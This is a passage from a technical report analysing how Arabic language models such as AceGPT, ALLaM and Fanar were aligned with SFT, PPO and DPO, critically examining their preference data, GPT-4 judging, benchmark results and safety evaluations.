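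AceGPT has few safety measures. Huang and colleagues used ChatGPT to remove Quora questions with ethical problems, and trained with an Arabic translation of Llama 2's system prompt, which forbids harmful, racist, sexist and illegal content. They don't describe a set of refusals like SafetyQA or a moderation filter. They limited the model to academic research because they had not tested it for misinformation or bias.

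### A reward model built on GPT-4's choices

The team built the Arabic preference pairs from the 40,000 or so Quora questions it had used for SFT. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model wrote two answers to each question, and GPT-4 chose the better one without giving reasons. The team instructed GPT-4 to look for relevance, accuracy, helpfulness and enough detail, and to check that the answer followed "Arabic culture, customs, beliefs, and laws". The instructions did not specify which country's laws or whose customs to apply.

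GPT-4 chose whichever answer came first about 80 per cent of the time. The team therefore ran every comparison twice, with the answers swapped, and kept a pair only if GPT-4 chose the same answer both times. This left about 12,000 pairs, or about 30 per cent. The swap removes many arbitrary labels, but it does not guarantee that the remaining ones are meaningful. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer at random 80 per cent of the time would still choose the same answer both times for 32 per cent of pairs (0.8 × 0.2, counted twice).

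The better evidence for the labels is a comparison with human judgments on 800 examples, which gave a correlation of 0.84. If both sets of judgments were binary and evenly split, GPT-4 and the humans agreed on 92 per cent of pairs, far more often than InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another. The most likely explanation is that the 800 examples came from the pairs that had survived the swap, which are the easy ones, but the researchers do not make this clear or say who the human judges were.

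The other half of the preference data consisted of 12,000 English pairs, which the team sampled from three public collections with human labels: Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, and the OpenAssistant conversations. The team hoped these would help the reward model generalise and make it harder for AceGPT to exploit GPT-4's quirks. It initialised the reward model from Ziya, an open reward model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it for two passes over the data. The reward model, described in the abstract as "attuned to local culture and values", thus combined GPT-4's judgments of Arab preferences, the preferences of people who had judged English answers, and whatever Ziya had already learned.

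Huang and colleagues tested the finished reward model in two ways, but do not report its accuracy on pairs it had not seen. On 80 translated questions, its scores correlated with GPT-4's at about 0.6, which shows that it had partly learned to imitate GPT-4, the source of its Arabic labels. They also had it score true and false statements about Arab culture. Among statements with a reward above 1, true ones outnumbered false ones by two to one. But 45 per cent of the statements with a negative reward were also true, so a low score was weak evidence that a statement was false.

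### The PPO run

The team collected another 30,000 unused Quora questions for PPO. In each round the model answered 448 questions, and the team updated it once on each of two batches of 224. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the chat model and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the value model, which started as a copy of the reward model. The clipping threshold was 0.2, so moving a token's probability more than 20 per cent in the rewarded direction did not improve the training objective any further. The team limited rewards to between −5 and 5.

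The KL coefficient was 0.01, a tenth of the value in the earlier worked example. The low learning rate probably did more than the KL penalty to keep the models near their starting points.

Both sizes of AceGPT used the same reward model, which was trained on comparisons between answers. The smaller model generated all the Arabic answers in those comparisons, so the scores for the 13-billion-parameter model were based on a weaker model's answers.

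The group publishes its models under the name FreedomIntelligence and has released four sets of first-generation weights, a base and a chat version in each of two sizes. Huang and colleagues use the name AceGPT-chat for the model after both SFT and reinforcement learning, so only the two chat models were trained with PPO. They also released the reward model, which most builders keep private.

### ACVA, a test of cultural knowledge

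To measure localisation, the team built the Arabic Cultural and Value Alignment benchmark (ACVA), a set of short Arabic statements that a model must mark as true or false. One false statement, for example, describes the *agal*, the cord that holds a headscarf in place, as a type of shoe. The team took more than 50 topics from books on Arab culture, including 21 countries, food, funerals, calligraphy and Islamic law, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write the statements and the correct answers.

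Arabic speakers then checked half of the topics for relevance and correct labels. The full set has about 9,000 statements and the checked one about 2,400, which suggests that they rejected a large share of the statements they read. Even the paper's examples include a doubtful label, which marks as true the statement that Arabs bury their dead facing east and facing Mecca and Medina. Muslims do bury the dead facing Mecca, but Mecca is east only for people who live west of it.

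ACVA also measures less than its name suggests. It can show that a model recognises facts about Arab customs, but not that it behaves in ways Arab users would find appropriate. This limitation matters beyond AceGPT because the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, drew 58 of its datasets from ACVA, according to Middle East AI News' *Hugging Face introduces new Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard*.

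Huang and colleagues also tested how the choice of SFT data affects the ACVA score. Training on 40,000 examples from Alpaca-Arabic gave a score of 50.5. Adding 40,000 Quora examples raised it to 65.5, while adding the same number from ShareGPT lowered it to 38.6. They conclude that the Quora data teaches Arab culture and that ShareGPT reflects Western values. But adding Evol-Instruct, whose prompts are translated from English, also raised the score, to 61.7. Guessing should score about 50 on a balanced true-or-false test, and Western values alone would not make a model do worse than that on factual questions such as identifying a shoe. The score of 38.6 suggests instead that the model gives one answer too often or ignores the required format.

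### Results with and without PPO

The team compared each chat model with its SFT-only version. GPT-4 scored the models' answers and GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to two translated question sets, Vicuna-80 (80 questions) and AlpacaEval (805 questions). Three Arabic speakers also compared each model's Vicuna-80 answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo's, giving 240 judgments per model.

| Measure | 7B, SFT only | 7B, with PPO | 13B, SFT only | 13B, with PPO |
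|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACVA score | 42.48 | 69.53 | 74.18 | 75.02 |
| GPT-4's score on Vicuna-80, % of GPT-3.5 Turbo's | 92.01 | 94.82 | 95.14 | 100.88 |
| GPT-4's score on AlpacaEval, % of GPT-3.5 Turbo's | 91.35 | 93.81 | 93.05 | 97.95 |
| Human judgments: wins | 66 | 66 | 47 | 39 |
| Human judgments: ties | 70 | 79 | 90 | 137 |
| Human judgments: losses | 104 | 95 | 103 | 64 |

The largest change, a 27-point gain on ACVA for the smaller model, is probably misleading. Huang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model had more room to improve and that the reward model suited it better. However, the 7-billion-parameter base model had already scored between 68 and 75, depending on the table in the paper, when given a few worked examples. PPO therefore brought the chat model back to roughly the base model's level. It may have repaired the model's handling of true-or-false questions without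 teaching it anything about Arab culture.

In an outside test, the 7-billion-parameter base model's score varied with the prompt format. *ArabicMMLU* (2024), which introduced the exam questions of that name, reported 33.9 per cent with one combination of prompt language and answer letters and 26.9 per cent with another. Guessing gives 29.0 per cent. The chat model scored 46.9 and 47.0 per cent. SFT and PPO together had made the model much less sensitive to the format, but *ArabicMMLU* did not test the SFT-only versions, so these figures don't show which stage was responsible.

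The scores GPT-4 gave rose in all four comparisons, by 2.5 to 5.7 points. This is expected if PPO worked as designed, because GPT-4 had also produced the preference labels, and its prompts for labelling and judging specified almost the same qualities.

The human judgments are a better test, and they are mixed. Huang and colleagues emphasise the share of answers that won or tied, which rose after PPO from 56.7 to 60.4 per cent for the smaller model and from 57.1 to 73.3 per cent for the larger. But the smaller model won the same number of comparisons as before and lost only nine fewer. The larger model lost 39 fewer but won eight fewer, so PPO seems to have removed bad answers more than it added outstanding ones. Counting a tie as half a win, the larger model's score rose from 38 to 45 per cent.

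The paper gives each evaluator's counts separately, which few builders do. For the smaller model with PPO, one evaluator recorded 79 ties in 80 comparisons, another recorded 40 wins and 40 losses, and the third recorded 26 wins and 54 losses. The evaluators disagreed so much that nine fewer losses could easily be noise. The improvement in the larger model is more believable because all three sets of counts show fewer losses. But the paper does not establish that the same three people judged both versions, and nobody compared the two versions' answers side by side.

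### Whether GPT-4 can stand in for Arab users

Huang and colleagues chose GPT-4 because human feedback is expensive, and cited research in which AI feedback matched human feedback on summarisation. Their results support using GPT-4 when one answer is clearly better. GPT-4 rated AceGPT's 7-billion-parameter chat model about 20 points above Jais-13B, and the three human evaluators preferred it in 65, 66 and 67 of the 80 Vicuna comparisons, an average of 82.5 per cent.

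(Jais-13B still did better on multiple choice. On a translated test of general knowledge its chat model scored 41.1 per cent, against 35.2 for AceGPT's 13-billion-parameter chat model. Huang and colleagues think the academic tasks in Jais's SFT data may explain this.)

GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed when the answers were closer in quality. On Vicuna-80, GPT-4 rated the larger AceGPT slightly above GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 100.88 per cent of its score, but the Arabic speakers gave AceGPT 39 wins and 64 losses on the same questions. A preference stage involves many such close comparisons because both answers in a pair come from the same model. The swap test discarded most of the pairs on which GPT-4's judgements were inconsistent, and these may well have included questions of custom or religion on which Arabs themselves disagree.

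The human evaluators were also a narrow sample of 11 native speakers, seven women and four men, all with postgraduate qualifications. In the acknowledgements, Huang and colleagues thank KAUST graduate students for the Arabic evaluations. They call the evaluators diverse but do not list their nationalities or dialects. They also say that they treat the Arabic language as a good proxy for Arab culture and overlook differences between groups of Arabs. So even perfect agreement between GPT-4 and these evaluators would not show that GPT-4 reflects the views of Arabs from other backgrounds. AceGPT's results reasonably support using AI feedback as a cheap way to improve general answer quality in Arabic, but they offer little evidence that the feedback captured Arab values.

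### Native alignment

In 2024 the group turned to pretraining. In *Alignment at Pre-training! Towards Native Alignment for Arabic LLMs*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2024) propose native alignment, which means rewriting unwanted text before a model learns from it. They hypothesize that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge during pretraining, while later stages mostly teach it which style to use with users. If so, cleaner pretraining text should leave less for SFT and preference training to correct. Developers of English models can discard bad documents, but Arabic text is too scarce for that.

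The procedure has four steps:

1. Remove duplicates from the web text.
2. Have GPT-4 rewrite about 10,000 samples. Its instructions are to fix grammar and formatting, delete advertisements and web debris, and exclude content that is "illegal or culturally offensive in Arabic contexts". It should otherwise preserve the knowledge in the text, and may reject a passage that is beyond repair.
3. Train a small model, Qwen1.5-4B-Chat, on the before-and-after pairs.
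4. Use the small model to rewrite the rest, which would cost too much with GPT-4.

The team processed 10 billion tokens this way in 48 hours, and the project as a whole used 2,048 GPUs. To measure the effect of the rewriting, the researchers ran OpenAI's moderation tool on 8,000 Arabic texts. The average score fell by 32 per cent for sexual content, 27 per cent for hate, 21 per cent for harassment and 17 per cent for violence. The scores were already low before the rewriting (0.0067 for hate, for example), so most of these texts probably needed copy-editing more than moderation.

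Rewriting can also introduce factual errors. Liang and colleagues reviewed 90 pairs by hand and judged the rate of invented content acceptable, but did not report the rate. In a side experiment with rewriting models trained on 1,000 random samples, GPT-4 rated the output's accuracy of information 6.3 out of 10 on average.

The main models, LLaMA3-Tamed-8B and LLaMA3-Tamed-70B, started from Meta's Llama 3. The team trained each on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text in several languages, and then on the 10 billion tokens of rewritten Arabic. On AraTrust, an Arabic test of truthfulness, ethics, safety and related qualities, the smaller model's score rose from 55.0 to 55.9 and the larger one's from 60.5 to 63.4. The ordinary text could account for some or all of these gains. It also weakens the claim to prevent problems at the source, because the models had already learned from Meta's data and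 unedited Arabic text before training on the rewritten documents.

A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of rewriting. The team trained Llama-3-8B on 12 billion tokens of original text, on 12 billion tokens of rewritten text, or on the original followed by the rewritten. Each version then went through SFT on the same 50,000 Arabic examples. The team translated 700 prompts into Arabic from BeaverTails, a set designed to provoke harmful output, and GPT-4 compared the models' answers. Rewritten text beat the same amount of original text on both harmlessness and helpfulness, which is fair evidence that the method helps. The model trained on both did best, but it had also trained on more text. Liang and colleagues report improvements over Llama-3-8B of up to 10.4 per cent for harmlessness and 4.8 per cent for helpfulness. The experiment again relied on GPT-4's standards throughout, since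 the rewriting was modelled on GPT-4's and GPT-4 also wrote the SFT answers and judged the results.

The researchers also compared native alignment with DPO. They used a preference dataset that FreedomIntelligence had published and trained for three passes.

| Test | Llama3-8B, SFT | Llama3-8B, SFT and DPO | LLaMA3-Tamed-8B, SFT | LLaMA3-Tamed-8B, SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU | 41.65 | 39.78 | 41.13 | 39.58 |
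| EXAMS (school exams) | 39.84 | 38.56 | 41.73 | 39.00 |
| ACVA, checked set | 55.56 | 60.11 | 66.64 | 68.24 |
| ACVA, full set | 57.10 | 61.53 | 66.96 | 66.01 |
| Average | 48.54 | 50.00 | 54.12 | 53.21 |

Liang and colleagues warn that the comparison is unfair because native alignment used far more data. They conclude that the two methods complement each other, though the table hardly supports this. Adding DPO to the Tamed model raised one score by 1.6 points and lowered the other three. DPO also lowered both exam scores in each model, much as preference training had lowered some of InstructGPT's benchmark scores. None of the four tests measures harmful output, so the results don't indicate which method makes a model safer.

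### AceGPT-v2 and the question of PPO

AceGPT v1.5 came between the two generations. According to *Arabic Stable LM* (2024), a report on another Arabic model, the group gradually enlarged Llama 2's vocabulary for this version and increased the SFT data tenfold, to 3.6 million examples. The second generation, AceGPT-v2, followed on 17 June 2024. FreedomIntelligence's *AceGPT-v2* (2024), the project's code page, describes it as the product of the native alignment paper, so the Tamed models and AceGPT-v2 appear to be the same work under two names.

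It is unclear whether AceGPT-v2 kept PPO. Liang and colleagues describe no reward model or PPO run, and their only preference training is the DPO comparison. But their paper is mainly about base models, and they stress that native alignment can coexist with later stages. The group also released chat versions, including FreedomIntelligence's *AceGPT-v2-8B-Chat*, which must have had further tuning of some kind. An undated SRIBD project page still lists "localized RLAIF", the team's name for PPO with AI feedback, as part of the work on AceGPT models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but it does not link RLAIF to a particular version.

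## ALLaM, trained with DPO on preferences checked by people

The National Center for AI in Riyadh, part of the government's Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), trained ALLaM with DPO after people had checked the preferred answers in the preference data. AceGPT's developers instead had GPT-4 choose the better answer in each Arabic preference pair. Bari and colleagues described ALLaM's pipeline in July 2024 and presented a revised version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

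The 2024 report covers four models. Three, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, started from Llama 2, and the team trained another 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. The team added Arabic tokens to the vocabulary of the Llama-based models and continued pretraining them on up to 1.2 trillion tokens, 45 per cent of which were Arabic. Half of the Arabic text was machine-translated from English. Without the translations, the team still had 270 billion Arabic tokens, more than twice the Arabic total for the first Jais.

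### Ultra-Instinct, the SFT set

The team called its SFT data Ultra-Instinct and described it as "not human generated, but rather, human driven". Domain experts, "prompt librarians" and local institutes for Arabic language, history and politics helped find sources. People or language models then decided whether a passage could serve as a training example, or whether a model could write one from it. The English examples came mainly from the public web, and the Arabic ones from public and proprietary sources, language models whose licences allow commercial use, and machine translation. Bari and colleagues don't say how much each source contributed, so readers can't compare the share of translated text with the roughly 60 per cent in Jais's Arabic data.

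The first version (v1) had 12 million examples, half English and half Arabic. For v2, the team halved the set by removing duplicates and near-duplicates, poor machine translations, and examples of unsuitable length. It also checked that the questions and commands were varied, and it had people assess random samples. The average prompt shrank from 147 words to 61, while the average answer grew from 97 to 136.

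To test the filtering, the team tuned one 13-billion-parameter model on each version.

| Test | SFT on v1 (12 million) | SFT on v2 (6 million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU | 68.0 | 68.5 | +0.5 |
| MMLU, translated into Arabic | 51.0 | 51.4 | +0.4 |
| MMLU, English | 63.8 | 63.3 | −0.5 |
| EXAMS, Arabic (school exams) | 56.8 | 56.8 | 0.0 |
| ACVA | 79.8 | 76.7 | −3.1 |
| ETEC (Saudi education tests) | 66.8 | 65.9 | −0.9 |

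Bari and colleagues conclude that the two versions performed equally well and that the result "clearly demonstrates the value of quality filtering". Five of the six scores changed by no more than a point, but the score on ACVA, a true-or-false test of Arab culture made by AceGPT's builders, fell by 3.1 points. ACVA has 8,710 statements, according to *ALLaM-1-13b-instruct*, SDAIA's model card for the 13-billion-parameter model, so the drop is too large to result from the choice of questions. It might still reflect chance differences between two training runs, or the filter may have removed some useful cultural material. Bari and colleagues do not discuss the drop.

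The experiment also lacks a control. If the team had tuned a third model on a random half of v1 and it had done worse than the v2 model, that would have been evidence that the filter selected good examples. Without that comparison, v1 may just have had twice as many examples as a model needed to do well on these tests. All six tests are multiple-choice or true-or-false, so they provide little evidence of whether v2, with its longer answers, made the model better at conversation.

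The team had expected more data to help, despite research favouring small, carefully chosen SFT sets, and still held this view after the halving. In slides for the 2025 conference, Bari and colleagues summarised the lesson as "Less is not More and certainly not Enough", though they added on the same slide that quality matters a lot compared with quantity.

The SFT run was conventional. The team masked the prompts and trained for three epochs on v2, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 1,024. Six million examples would give about 17,600 updates, or more if the 6 million examples are whole conversations, because the team split each conversation into one sample per turn. A conversation with three exchanges becomes three samples, each ending with a different assistant reply and including all earlier exchanges as context.

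Long conversations revealed that Llama 2's tokenizer split the markers for the beginning and end of a sequence into several tokens, which the team had to patch. Over many runs, the researchers also found that the model became noticeably worse when as few as 1 per cent of the samples had empty answers or formatting errors.

### How the team made preference pairs

After SFT the models could hold a conversation, but their answers were terse and they had "limited guardrails". The preference stage was meant to fix both. Bari and colleagues built the data in four steps:

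1. They took prompts from early testers of the model and from a hand-picked set. The subjects included ethical dilemmas, Middle Eastern culture, religions, illegal activities, human rights, local knowledge and the assistant's personality.
2. They used the testers' feedback to identify a good answer to each prompt. Where there was none, a model wrote an answer and a person checked it.
3. They added a rejected answer, either from the model in training (on-policy) or from a similar model (off-policy).
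4. They sampled ten more answers to each prompt, varying the settings that control randomness, and used these as additional rejected answers.

The first three steps produced 25,854 triplets of prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer, in English and Arabic. This is not far below the 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model. The fourth step should have produced 258,540 more rejected answers, and after filtering the team had about 245,000 pairs. If that total includes the original triplets, the filter removed 14 per cent of the pairs. If it counts only the additional ones, the filter removed 5 per cent. SDAIA's card for the 13-billion-parameter model lists 260,000 preference pairs, which is what 258,540 rounds to, so the card may give the count before filtering. (The card also lists 7 million SFT examples, a million more than v2 had.)

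The team says it chose to make less data than pipelines that use AI feedback at scale, and to have people review, edit and verify it. InstructGPT's raters ranked answers against one another, but ALLaM's reviewers made sure only that the chosen answer was good, and nobody verified that the rejected one was worse. Bari and colleagues argue that the chosen answers were so good that they were almost always better.

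This is a reasonable way to save time, since a person works on one good answer instead of ten comparisons. It works less well for prompts the model already answers well. If asked for the capital of Lebanon, an SFT model would probably answer Beirut in all ten samples, and all ten could enter the data as rejected answers. DPO would then lower their probability relative to the chosen answer, which is also Beirut. The filter may have caught such cases, but the report doesn't explain what it removed.

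The pairs also contain less human judgment than you might expect from their number, because each chosen answer appears in nine or ten pairs on average, always against one the reviewers had not approved. The model can learn whatever distinguishes edited answers from its own raw samples. If the reviewers preferred fuller answers, the pairs would have taught the model to write longer ones, which would make it less terse.

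The report gives almost no information about the reviewers. It doesn't include the number of testers, their countries or dialects, any written guidelines or a rate of agreement. An appendix on authors' roles lists eight people who worked on red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour, so staff did some of the adversarial work. The missing details matter more for ALLaM than they would for a general-purpose dataset, because the prompts deal with religion and human rights, on which people in Riyadh, Beirut and Tunis may disagree. Readers know that somebody approved the chosen answers, but not whose idea of a good answer they express.

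### The DPO run, and what noisy pairs did

The team trained for one epoch with a batch size of 512, or about 479 updates for 245,000 pairs. The learning rate started at 9 × 10⁻⁷ and fell to 5 × 10⁻⁷. The report gives a "KL penalty" of 0.1, which is presumably the coefficient β in the DPO loss and matches the value in the earlier worked example. DPO used less than 3 per cent as many updates as SFT, and its learning rate began at less than a fifth of the SFT rate.

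In earlier experiments with small datasets, the team saw the model deteriorate when as little as 0.1 per cent of the data was noisy, meaning that a pair was mislabelled or its chosen answer was poor. Some early DPO models, trained on data that nobody had fully checked, repeated themselves or wrote incoherently. Bari and colleagues say they don't know whether a larger dataset would make the model robust to such noise.

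This sensitivity is surprising, because InstructGPT's raters disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons and the resulting models did not collapse. The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of noise differ. When raters disagree, both answers are usually readable, so a wrong label does little harm, whereas a chosen answer that is empty, garbled or badly formatted teaches the model to produce broken text. ALLaM's sampling method would also have multiplied such mistakes, since one bad chosen answer could appear in as many as eleven pairs. In the final dataset, 26 bad chosen answers would have been enough to reach 0.1 per cent.

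Still, the evidence is anecdotal, because the team doesn't report how many runs failed, how large the datasets were or which settings it used. A weak KL penalty or too many passes through a small dataset might also produce repetitive text. In the conference slides, Bari and colleagues advise other developers to emphasise the KL penalty, which is also consistent with a weak penalty being the cause. The safest lesson for other teams is to read the chosen answers before training on them.

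### Why DPO and not PPO

Bari and colleagues chose DPO because of "logistical constraints rather than a performance comparison", namely their computing setup and a lack of time. They had no significant trouble using off-policy data with DPO, and found that it allowed faster iteration and that its training dynamics were easier to understand. They planned to explore PPO later.

Model size may explain the constraint, even though the ALLaM project had between 128 and 1,024 A100 GPUs at various times. PPO runs four models together, and for the largest ALLaM, two of them would each have had 70 billion parameters. AceGPT's builders, who had 24 GPUs for pretraining, completed a PPO run, but their largest model had 13 billion parameters. Software may also have been an obstacle for the ALLaM team, which had built its training code around its own modified version of Nvidia's Megatron-LM.

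ALLaM is therefore not evidence that DPO suits Arabic better than PPO. Comparing its results with AceGPT's does not show which method is better either, because the two projects also differed in their base models, SFT data and source of labels.

### What Arabic speakers preferred

For its human evaluation, the team wrote an Arabic test covering linguistics, history, health, politics, coding, entertainment and ethics. Each domain had ten two-turn questions. Three evaluators read each pair of responses and could name a winner, call a tie or mark both as bad. The majority decided, and a fourth evaluator settled split votes. A good response had to be coherent, grammatical, reasonable, in the right language, and free of toxicity, hate speech and bias. The instructions did not cover dialect or cultural fit.

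The percentages for ALLaM-13B in the 2025 version by Bari and colleagues correspond exactly to 140 verdicts per opponent, one for each turn of the 70 questions. GPT-4 won 55 of these and ALLaM 17, with 57 ties and 11 verdicts that both answers were bad. ALLaM won more often than it lost against each of the other three opponents, Jais-30B and the Command R and Command R+ models from the Canadian company Cohere. From narrowest to widest, the results were 54 wins to 48, 47 to 35 and 61 to 25. The first two could be due to chance, but the third margin is clearly too large for that.

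That is still a good result for a 13-billion-parameter model, since Command R+ has 104 billion. The team also converted the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, and these placed ALLaM-13B second, behind GPT-4 and level with Command R+. The team did not test an SFT-only version of ALLaM this way.

### MT-Bench and a possible swap of languages

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. For the Arabic version, the team had GPT-4 translate the questions and had people revise them to suit Arab culture. Bari and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter ALLaM had the best Arabic score of all the models tested. These are some of the averages, out of 10:

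| Model | Labelled "English" | Labelled "Arabic" |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 70B | 7.44 | 8.19 |
| ALLaM 13B | 7.34 | 7.57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.55 | 8.12 |
| Command R+ | 7.41 | 7.97 |
| Jais-30B (v3) | 5.86 | 6.28 |
| AceGPT 13B | 5.44 | 6.33 |

The Arabic and English labels may be swapped. All six models appear to do better in Arabic than in English, which would be strange for GPT-3.5 Turbo and for AceGPT, whose base model was trained mostly on English. SDAIA's card for ALLaM-13B gives the same pairs of turn scores with the languages reversed, 7.67 and 7.01 for Arabic and 7.9 and 7.23 for English. SDAIA's *ALLaM-2-7b-instruct*, the card for the 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, also lists the competitors' scores with the languages reversed.

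If the cards are right, ALLaM-70B scored 7.44 in Arabic, slightly behind GPT-3.5 Turbo at 7.55, and its best score was in English. The gap is small either way, but the claim to the best Arabic performance depends on which model scored higher. The team kept the original labels in the 2025 version.

### The missing comparison

The team claims in the abstract that "extensive alignment with human preferences can significantly enhance" a model's performance relative to larger models with poorer alignment. To support this, the team would need to compare the SFT model before and after DPO. The July 2024 report, including its appendix of benchmark results, has no such comparison. The main text of the 2025 version repeats the claim without adding one, and omits the DPO settings and the discussion of PPO.

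One can roughly gauge the effect of DPO by comparing the final model with the 13-billion-parameter model tuned on Ultra-Instinct v2, which had presumably not gone through DPO. The report gives scores for both on the same six tests. The final model scores lower on five of them, though by no more than half a point on ArabicMMLU, the translated MMLU and ETEC. The largest fall, 1.9 points, is on an exam set of only 537 questions. English MMLU fell by 1.5 points, but SDAIA's card gives the final model a higher score than the report does, so the scoring method may explain the difference. ACVA rose by 1.9 points. Bari and colleagues do not present these models as a before-and-after pair, and they may differ in other ways.

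On ArabicMMLU, the gain after pretraining came almost entirely from SFT. The base model scored 51.5, the model tuned on v2 68.5, and the final model 68.1. As with InstructGPT, a small fall in benchmark scores doesn't mean that preference training failed, but these scores can't show that it worked either. DPO was supposed to fix terse answers and weak guardrails, and the report gives neither answer lengths nor refusal rates before and after.

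The comparison with larger models is equally indirect. ALLaM-13B scored 68.1 on ArabicMMLU, against 62.4 for the 30-billion-parameter Jais chat model. But ALLaM was already ahead by 51.5 to 45.2 before either model was aligned, so better pretraining could explain the whole lead.

### Where safety comes in

ALLaM's published safety work consists mainly of red-teaming by staff and preference-data prompts on illegal activities, ethics and other "attack vectors". The 2024 report refers to "comprehensive safety training" but doesn't give the number of harmful requests among the 25,854 triplets. It also doesn't describe the chosen answers to those requests, which matters because polite refusals would teach a model quite different habits from careful partial answers.

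The tests grouped under "Safety and Alignment" are ACVA, an English ethics set and two tests of truthfulness. One of these, AraTruthfulQA, has 285 questions that GPT-4 translated and people localised, and another 256 that people wrote for cultural relevance. None of the four tests measures how often a model helps with a dangerous request or refuses a harmless one.

The team describes no moderation filter. SDAIA optimised the models to run without a system prompt, so an ALLaM download lacks the long list of prohibitions that came with Jais-chat. The model cards leave further safety measures to developers, and SDAIA's card for the model trained from scratch recommends robust content filtering. The missing refusal rates are therefore a serious gap.

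### The 7B preview

*ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview* is the model card for a 7-billion-parameter ALLaM that was trained from scratch and has downloadable weights. HUMAIN, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, now hosts the card, which still lists SDAIA's centre as the developer. Other teams can build on the weights, as Yehia's developers did.

The card lists 7 million instructions and 260,000 preference pairs, the same numbers as for the older 13-billion-parameter model. The team may have reused its alignment data, or copied the figures from one card to the next. There are two revisions of the weights, but no account of what changed between them.

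ALLaM had mixed results on an Arabic test of instruction following, in which each of the 535 prompts contains two to four demands that a program can check. It met every demand in 31 per cent of the prompts, compared with 10 per cent for AceGPT-v2-8B and 17 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter Jais from the 2024 family. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model similar in size to ALLaM, met every demand in 52 per cent. Despite its training on millions of Arabic examples, ALLaM evidently learned to follow detailed instructions less well than Llama did from Meta's post-training.

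ALLaM did far better on the Saudi school curriculum, scoring 91.8 per cent on multiple-choice questions from the education ministry's online platform. GPT-4o scored 92.0 on these questions but beat ALLaM by 11 points on ArabicMMLU, whose questions aren't specific to Saudi Arabia. ALLaM also beat GPT-4o on ACVA, 76.3 to 72.5. Still, the close result on the Saudi curriculum suggests that this small model had seen a good deal of Saudi teaching material. At least one member of the team worked on education data for SFT. Some test questions may also have been in the training data, a possibility the card does not address.

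The card's acknowledgements list 28 human evaluators by name. This is the most specific public information about the people who judged ALLaM's output, but the card does not specify whether they labelled preference data, took part in the human evaluation or both.

### ALLaM 34B and HUMAIN Chat

The 2025 version by Bari and colleagues adds a 34-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. The team included SFT data in pretraining, which it had previously avoided. In the second pretraining phase, which combined English and Arabic, instruction data made up 12 per cent of the text, and the share of machine-translated Arabic fell from 22.5 to 16 per cent. A base model trained this way has already learned to answer instructions, so comparing it with its chat version would understate what the instruction data contributed. The 34-billion-parameter chat model scored 76.0 on ArabicMMLU, level with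 the 70-billion-parameter model, but scored four points lower on the Saudi ETEC tests.

The main text describes the same 25,854 triplets but doesn't specify which models the team trained on them. It also states that the team did not deliberately include dialect datasets in pretraining. Web pages brought in some dialect, in unknown proportions, and the team left dialect testing for future work.

On 25 August 2025, HUMAIN launched HUMAIN Chat, a web and phone app that runs on ALLaM 34B. By then the company had taken over ALLaM and its development team from SDAIA, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to launch a powerful new Arabic AI model suite*. The article also describes the new 34B model as trained from scratch. This model may be the one from the conference paper or a later one of the same size.

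HUMAIN (2025) says in its launch statement that it refined the model with input from more than 600 domain experts and 250 evaluators. Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia’s Humain is pushing Arabic AI to the global frontier*, which quotes the company's deputy chief executive, Yaser Al-Onaizan, reports that the same people validated and refined the training sets. Neither account mentions whether they ranked answers, edited them or reviewed source texts, or which countries and dialects they represented. An older figure of more than 400 experts and 160 government organisations, repeated in *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), refers to compiling the training dataset. None of these people should be counted as preference raters.

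HUMAIN's statement gives no SFT or preference counts, no algorithm and no safety results. The company writes that Cohere "independently verified" the model on MMLU as the most advanced Arabic language model built in the Arab world, but it gives no score. A score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, could not support the company's other claim, that the model is deeply aligned with Islamic and Middle Eastern culture. HUMAIN also says that language models become more capable the more people use them. That is true only if the developer collects conversations and trains on them, and HUMAIN does not say whether it does.

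*UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, an outside study, put 23 prompts to HUMAIN Chat five times each and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 score the 115 replies. The averages were 4.54 out of 5 for safety and 4.21 for keeping to the requested dialect. These scores are encouraging, but each category had only a handful of prompts, and the judges were again language models. HUMAIN Chat is also a closed service that may have its own system prompt and filters, so the good safety score may not come from the model's training.

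## Fanar 1.0 and 2.0, from DPO to a redesigned pipeline

The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Doha, also trained its Fanar models with DPO. QCRI relied mainly on language models for new preference judgments, whereas SDAIA had people check ALLaM's preferred answers. QCRI has released two generations of Fanar, a year apart. *Fanar* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) covers the first and explains many of the problems that shaped it.

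### Two models behind one assistant

QCRI built two language models for Fanar 1.0. It trained the 7-billion-parameter Fanar Star from scratch on about 3 trillion tokens, making several passes through a collection of about 1 trillion tokens of Arabic, English and code. The 8.8-billion-parameter Fanar Prime started from the base version of Gemma 2 9B, which Google had already trained on 8 trillion tokens. QCRI continued its pretraining with one pass through the same collection.

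Both models ran in the chat service at the same time. A classifier sent questions on science, mathematics and reasoning to Prime, which was better at them, and most other questions to Star. Later papers test Prime under the name Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, so their results for "Fanar-1" are weak evidence about Star, the model that answered most users. This presumably applies to the experiment with translated UltraChat data described earlier.

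### SFT in two stages

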